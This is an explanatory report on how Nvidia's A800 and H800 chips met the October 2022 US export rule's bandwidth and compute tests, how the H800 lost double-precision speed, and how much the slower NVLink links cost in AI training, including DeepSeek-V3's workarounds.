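# Nvidia's A800 and H800 compared with the A100 and H100 under the October 2022 US export rule

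## What the October 2022 rule measured in a chip

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 data-centre chips for customers in China after the United States restricted exports of its A100 and H100 in October 2022. The new chips matched the originals' peak speed in AI calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The H800 also lost nearly all of the H100's speed in the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China until a second rule stopped the sales in October 2023.

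### The hardware

All four chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training an AI model is a similar job. The training software measures the error in the model's predictions on a batch of examples, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce it. Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which splits well across the thousands of small arithmetic units on a GPU. Manufacturers quote a GPU's peak speed in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (trillions of operations of any kind per second, including whole-number arithmetic).

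A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory. The biggest version of the A100 has 80 GB, and a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, takes up 350 GB at two bytes per parameter before training adds working data. Developers therefore split the work across many GPUs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes AI work at scale as a matter of "aggregating enormous numbers of AI chips". The GPUs have to exchange partial results throughout the run, and a GPU without the data for its next calculation sits idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that bandwidth between chips has to be high so that they don't spend too much of the training run waiting.

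The 2022 rule used only figures that appear on a chip's datasheet, namely peak compute and bandwidth. A datasheet does not give the speed of a real training run, which also depends on the model, the software and the number of chips.

An Nvidia GPU exchanges data with the rest of the system mainly through PCIe and NVLink. PCIe is the standard connection between a computer and the cards plugged into it. NVLink is Nvidia's own, much faster direct connection between GPUs in one server. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists 600 GB/s for NVLink, counting both directions, and 64 GB/s for PCIe. Nvidia's H100 specifications list 900 GB/s and 128 GB/s, respectively.

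PCIe is also the name of one of the two forms in which Nvidia sold the chips, a plug-in card for an ordinary server. The other form, SXM, is a module that sits with several others on a purpose-built board and can draw more power. Both forms of the A100 reach 600 GB/s over NVLink, but the card needs a bridge to do so, and the bridge connects only two GPUs.

Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, or double precision, which uses 64 bits. AI training needs less precision and mostly uses 16 bits (FP16) or fewer. The A100 peaks at 19.5 TFLOPS in FP64, 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and 624 TOPS on 8-bit integers (INT8).

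The same datasheet lists a second, asterisked FP16 figure of 624 TFLOPS for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern. According to Nvidia's technical account of the A100, the chip can exploit such patterns to double its throughput. The figure without the doubling is the dense figure. Nvidia's web page for the H100 lists only the doubled values in the formats that matter most for AI, so its FP16 figure of 1,979 TFLOPS corresponds to about 989 dense.

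### From a letter to a rule

The first restriction came in a private notice from the US government to Nvidia on 26 August 2022. Nvidia now needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100, the forthcoming H100 or complete systems containing them to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company's filing to investors, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The rival chipmaker AMD reported restrictions at the same time, and Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to Fortune (2022).

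Export lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022) describes it as a rarely used way to require a licence where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that goods will be put to military use.

The letter covered the two named chips and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer speed, according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The two-part test in the later rule originated in this letter. Within days the government allowed Nvidia to continue developing the H100 in China and to handle A100 and H100 orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. Sales to Chinese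 customers still needed a licence.

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule, whose preamble cited China's use of advanced computing for military planning, for the design of nuclear and other weapons, and for surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The chip controls took effect on 21 October. They added two entries to the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 for chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers containing a 3A090 chip. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of a BIS briefing for exporters, Kendler (2022) answered a question about the August letters by saying that the October rule now governed. She would not confirm that BIS had sent any.

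An exporter needed a licence to send a 3A090 chip to China. BIS could grant one, but it reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse them by default.

### The two tests

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more, over all inputs and outputs, to or from chips other than volatile memories
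- a score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the bit length of an operation multiplied by the chip's TOPS

A year later, BIS named the score total processing performance (TPP). A chip was outside the entry if its transfer rate was 599 GB/s, however much compute it had, or if its TPP was 4,799, however fast its links were.

A chip that missed one test could still be on the control list under a lower entry, 3A991.p. BIS created this entry for chips with either 8 TOPS or more or 150 GB/s or more, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. The entry carried only anti-terrorism controls, aimed at countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, and did not by itself require a licence for China.

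The transfer-rate test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated speed. On a plain reading, a manufacturer could not avoid the test by shipping a full-speed chip with a software cap that the buyer could later remove.

"Over all inputs and outputs" means that PCIe bandwidth counts along with NVLink, so the A100's total is 664 GB/s and the H100's is 1,028 GB/s. With PCIe unchanged, an A100 needed its NVLink bandwidth below 536 GB/s to fall under the 600 GB/s threshold, and an H100 needed it below 472 GB/s.

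The rule's 600 GB/s threshold did not count traffic between a chip and its volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off and includes the fast memory packaged beside a GPU. The A100 exchanges data with its memory at 1,555 to 2,039 GB/s, depending on the version, and the H100 SXM at about 3,350 GB/s. If BIS had counted that traffic, both chips would have exceeded 600 GB/s without sending anything to another GPU, and the test would not have measured their suitability for a cluster.

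For both tests, BIS used the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure the chip. It defined TOPS as the theoretical maximum with every processing element running at once. BIS counted the dense value if a chip handled both sparse and dense matrices, and the format with the highest product if it supported several number formats. It also added together the contributions of different kinds of circuit on one chip, including analogue ones, so an unusual design did not exempt a chip.

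### The sums for the A100 and H100

The rule's technical notes give the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The A100 is just above both figures. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's numbers for dense computation.

| Chip and format | Dense peak speed | Bits | Bits × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 | 312 TFLOPS | 16 | 4,992 |
| A100, INT8 | 624 TOPS | 8 | 4,992 |
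| A100, FP64 | 19.5 TFLOPS | 64 | 1,248 |
| H100 SXM, FP16 | about 989 TFLOPS | 16 | about 15,800 |
| H100 SXM, FP8 | about 1,979 TFLOPS | 8 | about 15,800 |
| H100 SXM, FP64 | 67 TFLOPS | 64 | 4,288 |

The A100 exceeds the compute threshold of 4,800 by 4%. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the August letter had already used the A100 as its benchmark. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold, so a version below it would have lost over two thirds of the chip's AI compute. Reducing the bandwidth of the chip-to-chip links instead sacrificed far less performance.

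The A100 scores the same in FP16 and INT8 because the rule multiplies speed by bit length, and each halving of the bits doubles the chip's speed. In plain TOPS, it would have scored twice as high in INT8 as in FP16. The rule also counted dense values rather than the advertised sparse ones. With the sparse figures, the A100 would have scored 9,984, and the rule would have covered chips with about half its dense speed.

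Neither chip's double-precision (FP64) score reaches 4,800, so FP64 performance did not put either one on the list. It did count in another part of the same rule, which controlled goods for Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) in FP64, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a set volume. About 1,500 H100s, at 67 TFLOPS each, would reach the FP64 figure.

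The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records complaints that the word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, and the bureau agreed that the rule's formula was ambiguous. For example, the rule said to use the highest bit length of any input or output. Taken literally, a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and writes the result as a 32-bit number might count as doing 32-bit operations, which would double its score. This made no difference for the A100 and H100, which exceeded the threshold even on the lower count.

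### Why a chip had to meet both

Kendler told exporters that BIS had confined the rule to items of the greatest national security concern so that it would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". She described the targets as chips above 300 TOPS at 16 bits that could also send information to other chips very rapidly. These remarks explain why BIS wanted to leave most chips alone, but not why it chose link speed as the way to do so.

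The rule measured link speed as well as compute, presumably to avoid restricting gaming chips. A large training cluster needs chips that are fast at arithmetic and can exchange results quickly. Gaming chips have plenty of compute, but they work alone or nearly so and don't need fast links to other GPUs. A rule based on compute alone would probably have caught some of them.

Slow links kept Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, outside the 2022 rule, for example. In its quarterly report for the three months to April 2023, Nvidia (2023) mentioned the RTX 4090, along with the A800 and H800, only as a product that a future rule change might restrict. BIS dropped the bandwidth test in October 2023, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains, and Nvidia's filing that month listed the RTX 4090 among the chips that now needed a licence. The 2023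 rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres unless they scored 4,800 or more, so the RTX 4090 must already have been over the compute line.

A joint test is weak because a manufacturer can avoid it by bringing only one of the two numbers under its threshold. BIS seems to have known that the scope might be wrong, since it asked for public comments on whether a broader or different control was warranted. But government sources quoted in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, said they had assumed that Chinese buyers would have to make do with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They thought a new chip that stayed over one threshold and under the other would take several years to develop, as AI chips normally do. They had not realised that Nvidia could slow the links on an A100 after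 manufacturing it.

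## What Nvidia changed in the A800 and H800

The A800 reached the market within about a month of the October rule. On 7 November 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the chip in China, after reporters noticed Chinese computer sellers advertising it (Reuters, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*, 2022). A spokesperson said that the A800 "went into production in Q3". Nvidia's third fiscal quarter ended in October, so production may have started before the rule came out, in response to the August letter. At least two large Chinese server makers already listed the chip, one of them in a product it had previously promoted with an A100.

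Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023. It named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users but declined to say exactly how the chip differs from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. In early May, Nvidia was selling the chip to these companies but not yet shipping it in high volumes, according to a Reuters report that LBCI published as *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023).

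### The specifications

The table gives dense figures for AI arithmetic. FP64 has two values because these GPUs can do double-precision arithmetic on either ordinary cores or tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. The A100 and A800 rows describe the 80 GB versions.

| Chip | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP64, ordinary / tensor cores (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) | PCIe (GB/s) |
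|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 PCIe | 312 | none | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB | 1,935 | 600 | 64 |
| A800 PCIe | 312 | none | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB | 1,935 | 400 | 64 |
| A100 SXM | 312 | none | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB | 2,039 | 600 | 64 |
| A800 SXM | 312 | none | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB | 2,039 | 400 | 64 |
| H100 PCIe | about 756 | 1,513 | 26 / 51 | 80 GB | about 2,000 | 600 | 128 |
| H800 PCIe | about 756 | 1,513 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 80 GB | about 2,000 | 400 | 128 |
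| H100 SXM | about 989 | 1,979 | 34 / 67 | 80 GB | about 3,350 | 900 | 128 |
| H800 SXM | about 989 | 1,979 | about 1 / about 1 | 80 GB | about 3,350 | 400 | 128 |

The A800 is an A100 with a third less NVLink bandwidth. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for Lenovo server sellers, describes this as the only difference. Nvidia's datasheet for a 40 GB workstation version of the A800 also lists 400 GB/s for NVLink and the A100's full 9.7 TFLOPS in FP64.

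An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed*, said the A800 ran at 70% of the A100's speed. It took the figure from the Chinese site MyDrivers and scaled down the chip's compute figures to match. The specification sheets contradict this. Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, or to 67% of the A100's, and someone may have mistaken this for a cut in overall speed.

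Nvidia cut the H800 more than the A800. The H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s in both the PCIe and SXM versions, a third below the H100 PCIe and 56% below the H100 SXM. Nvidia also removed almost all of its double-precision (FP64) speed. Lenovo Press lists 0.8 TFLOPS for the H800 PCIe on both ordinary and tensor cores, although the same guide repeats Nvidia's marketing claim that the new generation triples FP64 performance. A sheet from the supplier Integral System lists the same number of cores for the H100 and H800 PCIe cards, but marks "Fast FP64" as "Yes" for the H100 and "No" for the H800.

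*Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of an H800 PCIe that agree with Nvidia's datasheets. The card has 114 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that contain a GPU's arithmetic units. Each SM could perform only two FP64 additions (16 bytes) per clock cycle, which at 1,755 MHz makes 400 billion additions a second for the whole card. Manufacturers count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, so the datasheet equivalent is 0.8 TFLOPS. The RTX 4090 gaming chip had the same FP64 rate per SM.

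The H800 showed no measurable loss of computing speed in the formats used for AI. With matrices of zeros, Luo and colleagues reached about 730 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,450 in FP8, both about 96% of the H100 PCIe's dense peak. With random numbers, FP16 speed fell to between 665 and 705 TFLOPS because the card hit its 350-watt power limit and slowed its clock. The H100 PCIe has about the same power limit.

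The figures for the H800 SXM rest on weaker evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these modules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), confirms the drop in NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s and mentions reduced FP64 performance without giving a figure. The FP64 figure of 1 TFLOPS comes from the Chinese-language blogger zrss, who found no official Nvidia specification and relied on resellers and video makers. That figure is probably right, because the H800 PCIe does FP64 at one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed, and the same ratio on the SXM module would give 67 ÷ 64, or 1.05 TFLOPS.

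According to LBCI, a specification sheet that Reuters saw listed the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. This fits Reuters' earlier report, which gave no exact figure and said only that Nvidia had cut the transfer speed by about half. Some early articles, including TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023), gave the bandwidth as 300 GB/s. Some writers seem to have halved 600 GB/s, the figure for the PCIe card.

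### Why both chips passed

The A800 and H800 both missed the bandwidth test in ECCN 3A090, so their compute did not matter. With PCIe included, as the rule required, their transfer rates were:

- A800: 400 + 64 = 464 GB/s
- H800: 400 + 128 = 528 GB/s

Both totals are below 600, so both chips were outside the main control even though their compute scores were still over the threshold of 4,800. The A800 scores 4,992, the same as the A100. The H800 scores about 12,100 as a card, about 2.5 times the threshold, and about 15,800 as an SXM module, about 3.3 times the threshold.

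Nvidia could have kept somewhat more bandwidth. NVLink consists of separate 50 GB/s links, twelve on the A100 and eighteen on the H100 SXM, so 400 GB/s corresponds to eight links. An A100 with ten links would have totalled 564 GB/s and complied with the rule, while an eleventh link would have raised the total to 614 GB/s, over the limit. An H100 with nine links would have totalled 578 GB/s and also complied. The highest compliant NVLink speeds were therefore 500 GB/s for the A800 and 450 GB/s for the H800. Nvidia may have wanted a margin in case BIS counted bandwidth differently, or the same NVLink speed for both products.

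The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". It did not explain how it enforced the limit and declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. On the H800, Nvidia said only that its "800 series products are fully compliant with export control regulations", in a statement quoted by TechPowerUp.

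### The other way to comply

Nvidia could instead have left the links unchanged and reduced compute. For the A100, a cut of about 4% would have brought its score from 4,992 to just under 4,800. Luo and colleagues list the A100 with 108 SMs and a top clock speed of 1,410 MHz, so Nvidia could have switched off five SMs or lowered the top speed to 1,355 MHz. The resulting chip would have kept all 600 GB/s of NVLink and fallen outside 3A090.

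The same approach would have made the H100 slower than the A100 it was meant to replace. The SXM module would have had to lose about 70% of its AI compute and the PCIe card about 60%, leaving each below 300 TFLOPS in FP16. Slowing the links was therefore the only sensible choice for the H100.

Nvidia may have had two reasons to slow the A100's links instead of cutting its compute by 4%. If it designed the A800 to satisfy the August letter, which covered chips roughly equivalent to the A100, an A100 at 96% speed might well have counted as one. The October rule also defined bit length ambiguously, so BIS might have counted a 16-bit operation with a 32-bit result as a 32-bit operation. Luo and colleagues found that the A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers almost as fast when it writes 32-bit results (303 TFLOPS against 311). If BIS had counted that way, the A100 would have scored 9,984, and Nvidia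 would have had to cut its compute by 52% instead of 4%. A chip below the bandwidth threshold fell outside the rule however its compute was counted.

### The double-precision cut

The H800's loss of FP64 speed is harder to explain. ECCN 3A090 did not require it, since even the H100's FP64 score is below the compute threshold, and the slower links had already taken the H800 out of the entry. The A800 met the same rule without losing FP64 speed. As a result, the H800 is far worse at scientific simulation than the older A800. In FP64, the A800 is 12 times as fast as the H800 PCIe on ordinary cores and 24 times as fast on tensor cores.

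Zhao and colleagues, who bought the H800 as customers, write that it has reduced FP64 performance and NVLink bandwidth "for regulatory compliance", but they do not name a provision. The Reuters report in LBCI says the export restrictions have two parts, the first of which caps a chip's ability to calculate extremely precise numbers, in order to limit military supercomputers. The 3A090 entry contains no such cap. The report is probably referring to the rule's definition of a supercomputer, which Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* also presents as a ban on processors.

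That definition (100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet) applies to whole systems, but it could also affect the sale of an individual chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for chips under several lower entries, including 3A991, if the exporter knew the chips would go into a supercomputer in China. It would refuse such licences by default. The A800 and H800 meet the description in 3A991.p, so a sale to a company building a large cluster could need a licence even though the chip had passed both tests.

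The cut to the H800's FP64 performance made the FP64 limit almost irrelevant. At 1 TFLOPS each, it takes 100,000 H800s to reach that limit, compared with about 1,500 H100s. But the H800 SXM kept its 67 TFLOPS in FP32, so about 3,000 of them reach the 200-petaflop FP32 limit. They would easily fit in the volume set by the rule, which holds 400 of the 4 by 4 by 6.5 foot racks BIS used to illustrate it, since 3,000 GPUs fill about 375 eight-GPU servers.

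The FP64 cut therefore doubled the number of chips a customer could put in one place before the definition applied, from about 1,500 to about 3,000. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s falls between the two. It reaches 137 petaflops in FP32, which is under the limit, but with the H100's FP64 speed it would have exceeded the limit of 100 petaflops in FP64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the cluster's size to "policy and regulatory constraints", which may refer to this limit or to the difficulty of buying chips. The definition might also explain why the A800 kept its FP64 speed, because it takes about 5,100 A800s to reach 100 petaflops. But if Nvidia wanted to keep large clusters clear of the definition altogether, the FP64 cut was only partly effective, because it left FP32 speed unchanged.

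Older US controls on computers fit the cut better in one respect, because their measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, excludes FP32 and counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of those operations by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule still includes a limit of 29 weighted teraflops, above which some licence exceptions are unavailable.

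For a server with eight H100 SXM modules, the lowest possible result is 8 × 34 × 0.3, or about 82, far above the limit of 29. Eight H800s come to about 7 even with the higher weight. Eight A800s come to between 23 and 140, depending on the weight and on whether the tensor cores count. If Nvidia used the calculation that gives the lowest result, the limit would explain why it cut FP64 on the H800 but not on the A800. One difficulty with this explanation is that the limit applies to computers, and Chinese companies such as Inspur and H3C sold their own servers with Nvidia's chips in them.

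Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have given a reason publicly. Most likely, Nvidia wanted to keep H800 systems from falling under the supercomputer controls, old or new, and could do so at little commercial cost because the chip's main customers were training AI models in 16 bits or fewer. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, which doesn't show which limit Nvidia had in mind.

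## How much slower the chips were in use

A GPU rarely comes near its peak speed in a real training run. Engineers measure how close it gets as utilisation, the arithmetic the model needs per second divided by the chip's dense peak. The best settings in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reached 59.7% utilisation on A100 servers and 40.8% on H100 servers, or about 186 and 403 TFLOPS. The H100 therefore trained about 2.2 times as fast as the A100, although its peak is 3.2 times as high. The paper attributes the H100's lower utilisation to more exposed communication, the time GPUs spend waiting for data from one another.

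The A800 and H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, so they could lose time in training only by waiting longer for data sent over NVLink.

### Which traffic uses NVLink

Developers split a large model across GPUs in several ways at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, describe four:

- **Data parallelism:** groups of GPUs hold copies of the model, work on different examples and combine their results at the end of each step.
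- **Pipeline parallelism:** each GPU holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next GPU.
- **Tensor parallelism:** several GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer and exchange partial results several times per layer.
- **Expert parallelism:** this applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few experts, and the GPUs send tokens to whichever GPU holds the right ones.

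Tensor parallelism needs by far the most bandwidth, so developers usually keep it inside one server, where NVLink connects the GPUs. Pipeline and data parallelism can run between servers over a separate network such as InfiniBand, which Nvidia's NVLink cut did not affect. Expert parallelism often uses both NVLink and the network between servers.

Li and colleagues trained models of 39 to 145 billion parameters on servers with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the same as the H800's. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the data exchanged. Across all the types of GPU they tested, these exchanges took 10% to 45% of each training step, compared with about 1% for pipeline and data parallelism. GPUs usually can't do other work during a tensor-parallel exchange, because the next calculation needs its result.

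### A simple model of the slowdown

The slowdown depends on f, the share of the original chip's step time spent on NVLink communication that does not overlap with computation. A transfer takes 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, so training time rises by a fraction 0.5f. A transfer takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long on the H800 SXM as on the H100, so training time rises by a fraction 1.25f. If f is 10%, training takes 5% longer on the A800 and 12.5% longer on the H800.

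This model assumes that transfer time depends only on bandwidth, but every transfer also has a fixed start-up delay. Li and colleagues needed messages of about 128 MB to use the full 400 GB/s. The model therefore overstates the slowdown for small messages. It also does so if engineers reorganise their software to send less over NVLink.

The model can also underestimate the slowdown, because it assumes that transfers which finish during calculation on an H100 will also do so on an H800. Suppose an H100 calculates for 10 milliseconds while a 6-millisecond transfer runs in the background. On an H800 the transfer takes 13.5 milliseconds, so the GPU waits 3.5 milliseconds for it to finish. The step takes 35% longer, even though f was zero on the H100.

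Chang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *FLUX*, trained GPT-3 and Llama 2 models on 128 A100s, with eight GPUs sharing each layer. Tensor-parallel communication took about 8% to 11% of the time, which implies that an A800 would have been 4% to 5.5% slower than an A100. Their software sends each block of results as soon as a GPU has calculated it, so some of the communication happens during calculation. This sped up training on H800s by up to 10%. In the test with the 10% gain, the H800s must previously have spent at least 9% of their time waiting for communication, which would make them at least 5% slower than H100s.

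The formulas in Li and colleagues' paper give another estimate for the H800. Dividing their expression for tensor-parallel time by their expression for calculation time, for a model of standard proportions, gives

(t − 1) × S ÷ (4 × h × C)

where t is the number of GPUs sharing a layer, S is the speed each GPU achieves while calculating, h is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and C is the bandwidth achieved in one direction. Their 145-billion-parameter model has a width of 12,288 and splits each layer across eight GPUs. If each GPU calculates at 600 TFLOPS and NVLink delivers the 190 GB/s or so that they measured, communication takes about 45% as long as calculation. With the H100's faster links it would take about 20% as long, so f is 17% and the H800 is 21% slower. For their 39-billion-parameter model, with four GPUs to a layer, the result is about 14%. The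 600 TFLOPS is an assumption, and the estimate allows for no overlap between communication and calculation.

Mixture-of-experts models can be slowed more. In *Comet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran several on one server with eight H800s, using standard software. Communication took 47% of the time on average in the forward pass, the part of a training step in which the model makes its predictions. The forward pass therefore took about 35% longer than it would have with the H100's links. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the software to overlap communication with calculation in much smaller pieces, and whole models ran 1.71 times as fast on average as with existing systems. An H100 owner could use the same software, but would have less waiting time to remove.

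### Estimates from May 2023

Before many H800s had shipped, industry experts told Reuters that the chip would probably take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs, The Japan Times reported. The full story, carried by LBCI, attributes the 10% to 30% estimate to Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a startup that helped customers train models on limited hardware. In the simple model, Rao's range corresponds to f between 8% and 24%. The estimates from Li and colleagues' formulas fall in the middle of Rao's range, so his was a good guess for software that did little to hide communication. Rao also thought that there were "ways to get around all this algorithmically".

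The doubling is much less plausible as a forecast. It requires an H100 to spend 80% of its time waiting for NVLink (f = 80%). Even a program that did nothing but communicate would take only 2.25 times as long on the H800. The figure came from an unnamed industry source, who seems to have meant it as an illustration. The source said that if a chip took twice as long to train a model, a company would have to spend $20 million instead of $10 million, which Alibaba or Baidu could afford.

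Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, said that AI companies saw the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". Tencent expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. That forecast shows why Chinese companies wanted the chip, but it compares the H800 with Tencent's existing systems rather than with the H100.

Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, thought the restriction would have mattered more if models were still getting bigger. Researchers were trying to shrink them, and a smaller model needs fewer chips and less communication between them.

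### Whether the gap would grow

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in the same week that "this gap will grow quickly over time", because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, since a gap that widened by itself would weaken the case for a stricter rule, but the hardware trend supports the prediction.

The 2022 rule's bandwidth threshold didn't depend on how fast a chip calculated, while Nvidia's unrestricted NVLink rose from 600 GB/s on the A100 to 900 GB/s on the H100 and 1,800 GB/s on the next generation, Blackwell. If Nvidia had kept selling export versions with 400 GB/s, the multiplier on f would have risen from 0.5 to 1.25 and then to 3.5. With f at 10%, a Blackwell chip for China would have been 35% slower than the original.

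f itself would probably have grown too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, or rose about 2.6-fold every two years. Suppose a chip spends 80 milliseconds of each step calculating and 20 waiting for NVLink. Two years later, a chip with the same links would need only 30 milliseconds to calculate but still wait for 20, so the waiting would go from 20% of the step to 40%. The new chip would be twice as fast as the old one instead of 2.6 times.

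Dally's conclusion is stronger than the reason he gives for it. Bigger training runs don't by themselves make NVLink more of a bottleneck. In the formula above, communication's share falls as the model gets wider, because the arithmetic grows faster than the data the GPUs exchange. The share rises when chips calculate faster over the same links, or when developers have to split each layer across more GPUs. The gap would therefore have grown with successive chips as Nvidia made them faster, even if nobody had trained larger models.

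Blackwell also extended NVLink from eight GPUs to as many as 72, so it could carry traffic that previously had to cross the network. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text for a user if communication were the only limit. They got about 67 tokens a second with one 50 GB/s InfiniBand connection per GPU, and about 1,200 with the 72-GPU NVLink system. Both figures are theoretical maximums, but they suggest that the older link speeds would have become a serious handicap for running models as well as training them. The rule changed before Nvidia could sell a Blackwell chip under it, so nobody observed the widening that Dally predicted.

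### Training runs on the A800

The best way to measure the slowdown would be to run the same program on two clusters that differ only in NVLink speed. Luo and colleagues compared a single H800 card with an A100 and an RTX 4090, so their tests can't isolate the effect of NVLink speed. Reports of real training runs are more relevant, but the runs differ in model, software and cluster size as well as in chips.

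*Skywork* (2023) describes a Chinese-English model trained on 512 A800s over 39 days, and *FLM-101B* (2023) describes a larger model trained on 24 servers with eight A800s each. Two A100 runs offer a rough comparison. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes one, and *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes the other, which used a GPT-3-sized model.

| Model | GPUs | Tensor parallelism | Utilisation |
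|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 512 A800s | no | 56.5% |
| FLM-101B | 192 A800s | yes | at least 51.3% |
| GPT-3 size (175 billion parameters) | 1,024 A100s | yes | about 45% |
| GLM-130B | A100s with 40 GB | yes | 32.5% or 43.3% |

The two A800 runs had higher utilisation despite their slower links. Skywork's developers avoided tensor parallelism because their model was small enough to train without it, so the run put little load on NVLink. FLM-101B is the better test of the slower links because it split layers across GPUs, and it still exceeded 160 TFLOPS per chip. But its developers had newer software than the 2021 team, and GLM-130B had to fit into GPUs with half the memory.

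GLM-130B has two figures because its developers recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and only the higher figure includes this repeated arithmetic. Including it adds 11 percentage points, far more than the 4% to 5.5% slowdown that the model predicts for the A800. The runs are consistent with that prediction and rule out a severe slowdown, such as the 30% that early reports suggested, but they can't be used to measure an effect this small.

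### DeepSeek's run on the H800

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. Almost all of this was pre-training, the first stage, which used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and took less than two months.

Slow links were a particular problem for this model because every token goes to eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, and DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Without countermeasures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation, so DeepSeek changed both the model and the training software.

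DeepSeek's clearest response to the NVLink cut was to train without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say was inefficient with the H800's limited bandwidth. It instead divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some results rather than storing them. GPUs sit idle while a pipeline fills and empties, and in Zhao and colleagues' measurements this took about 2 seconds of each 20-second step. H100 users also train with pipelines, so only part of that loss is due to the slower links.

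DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to hide the remaining communication. It feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends, so that a GPU can calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. This requires a second copy of the model's parameters in memory. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved the data sent in that direction.

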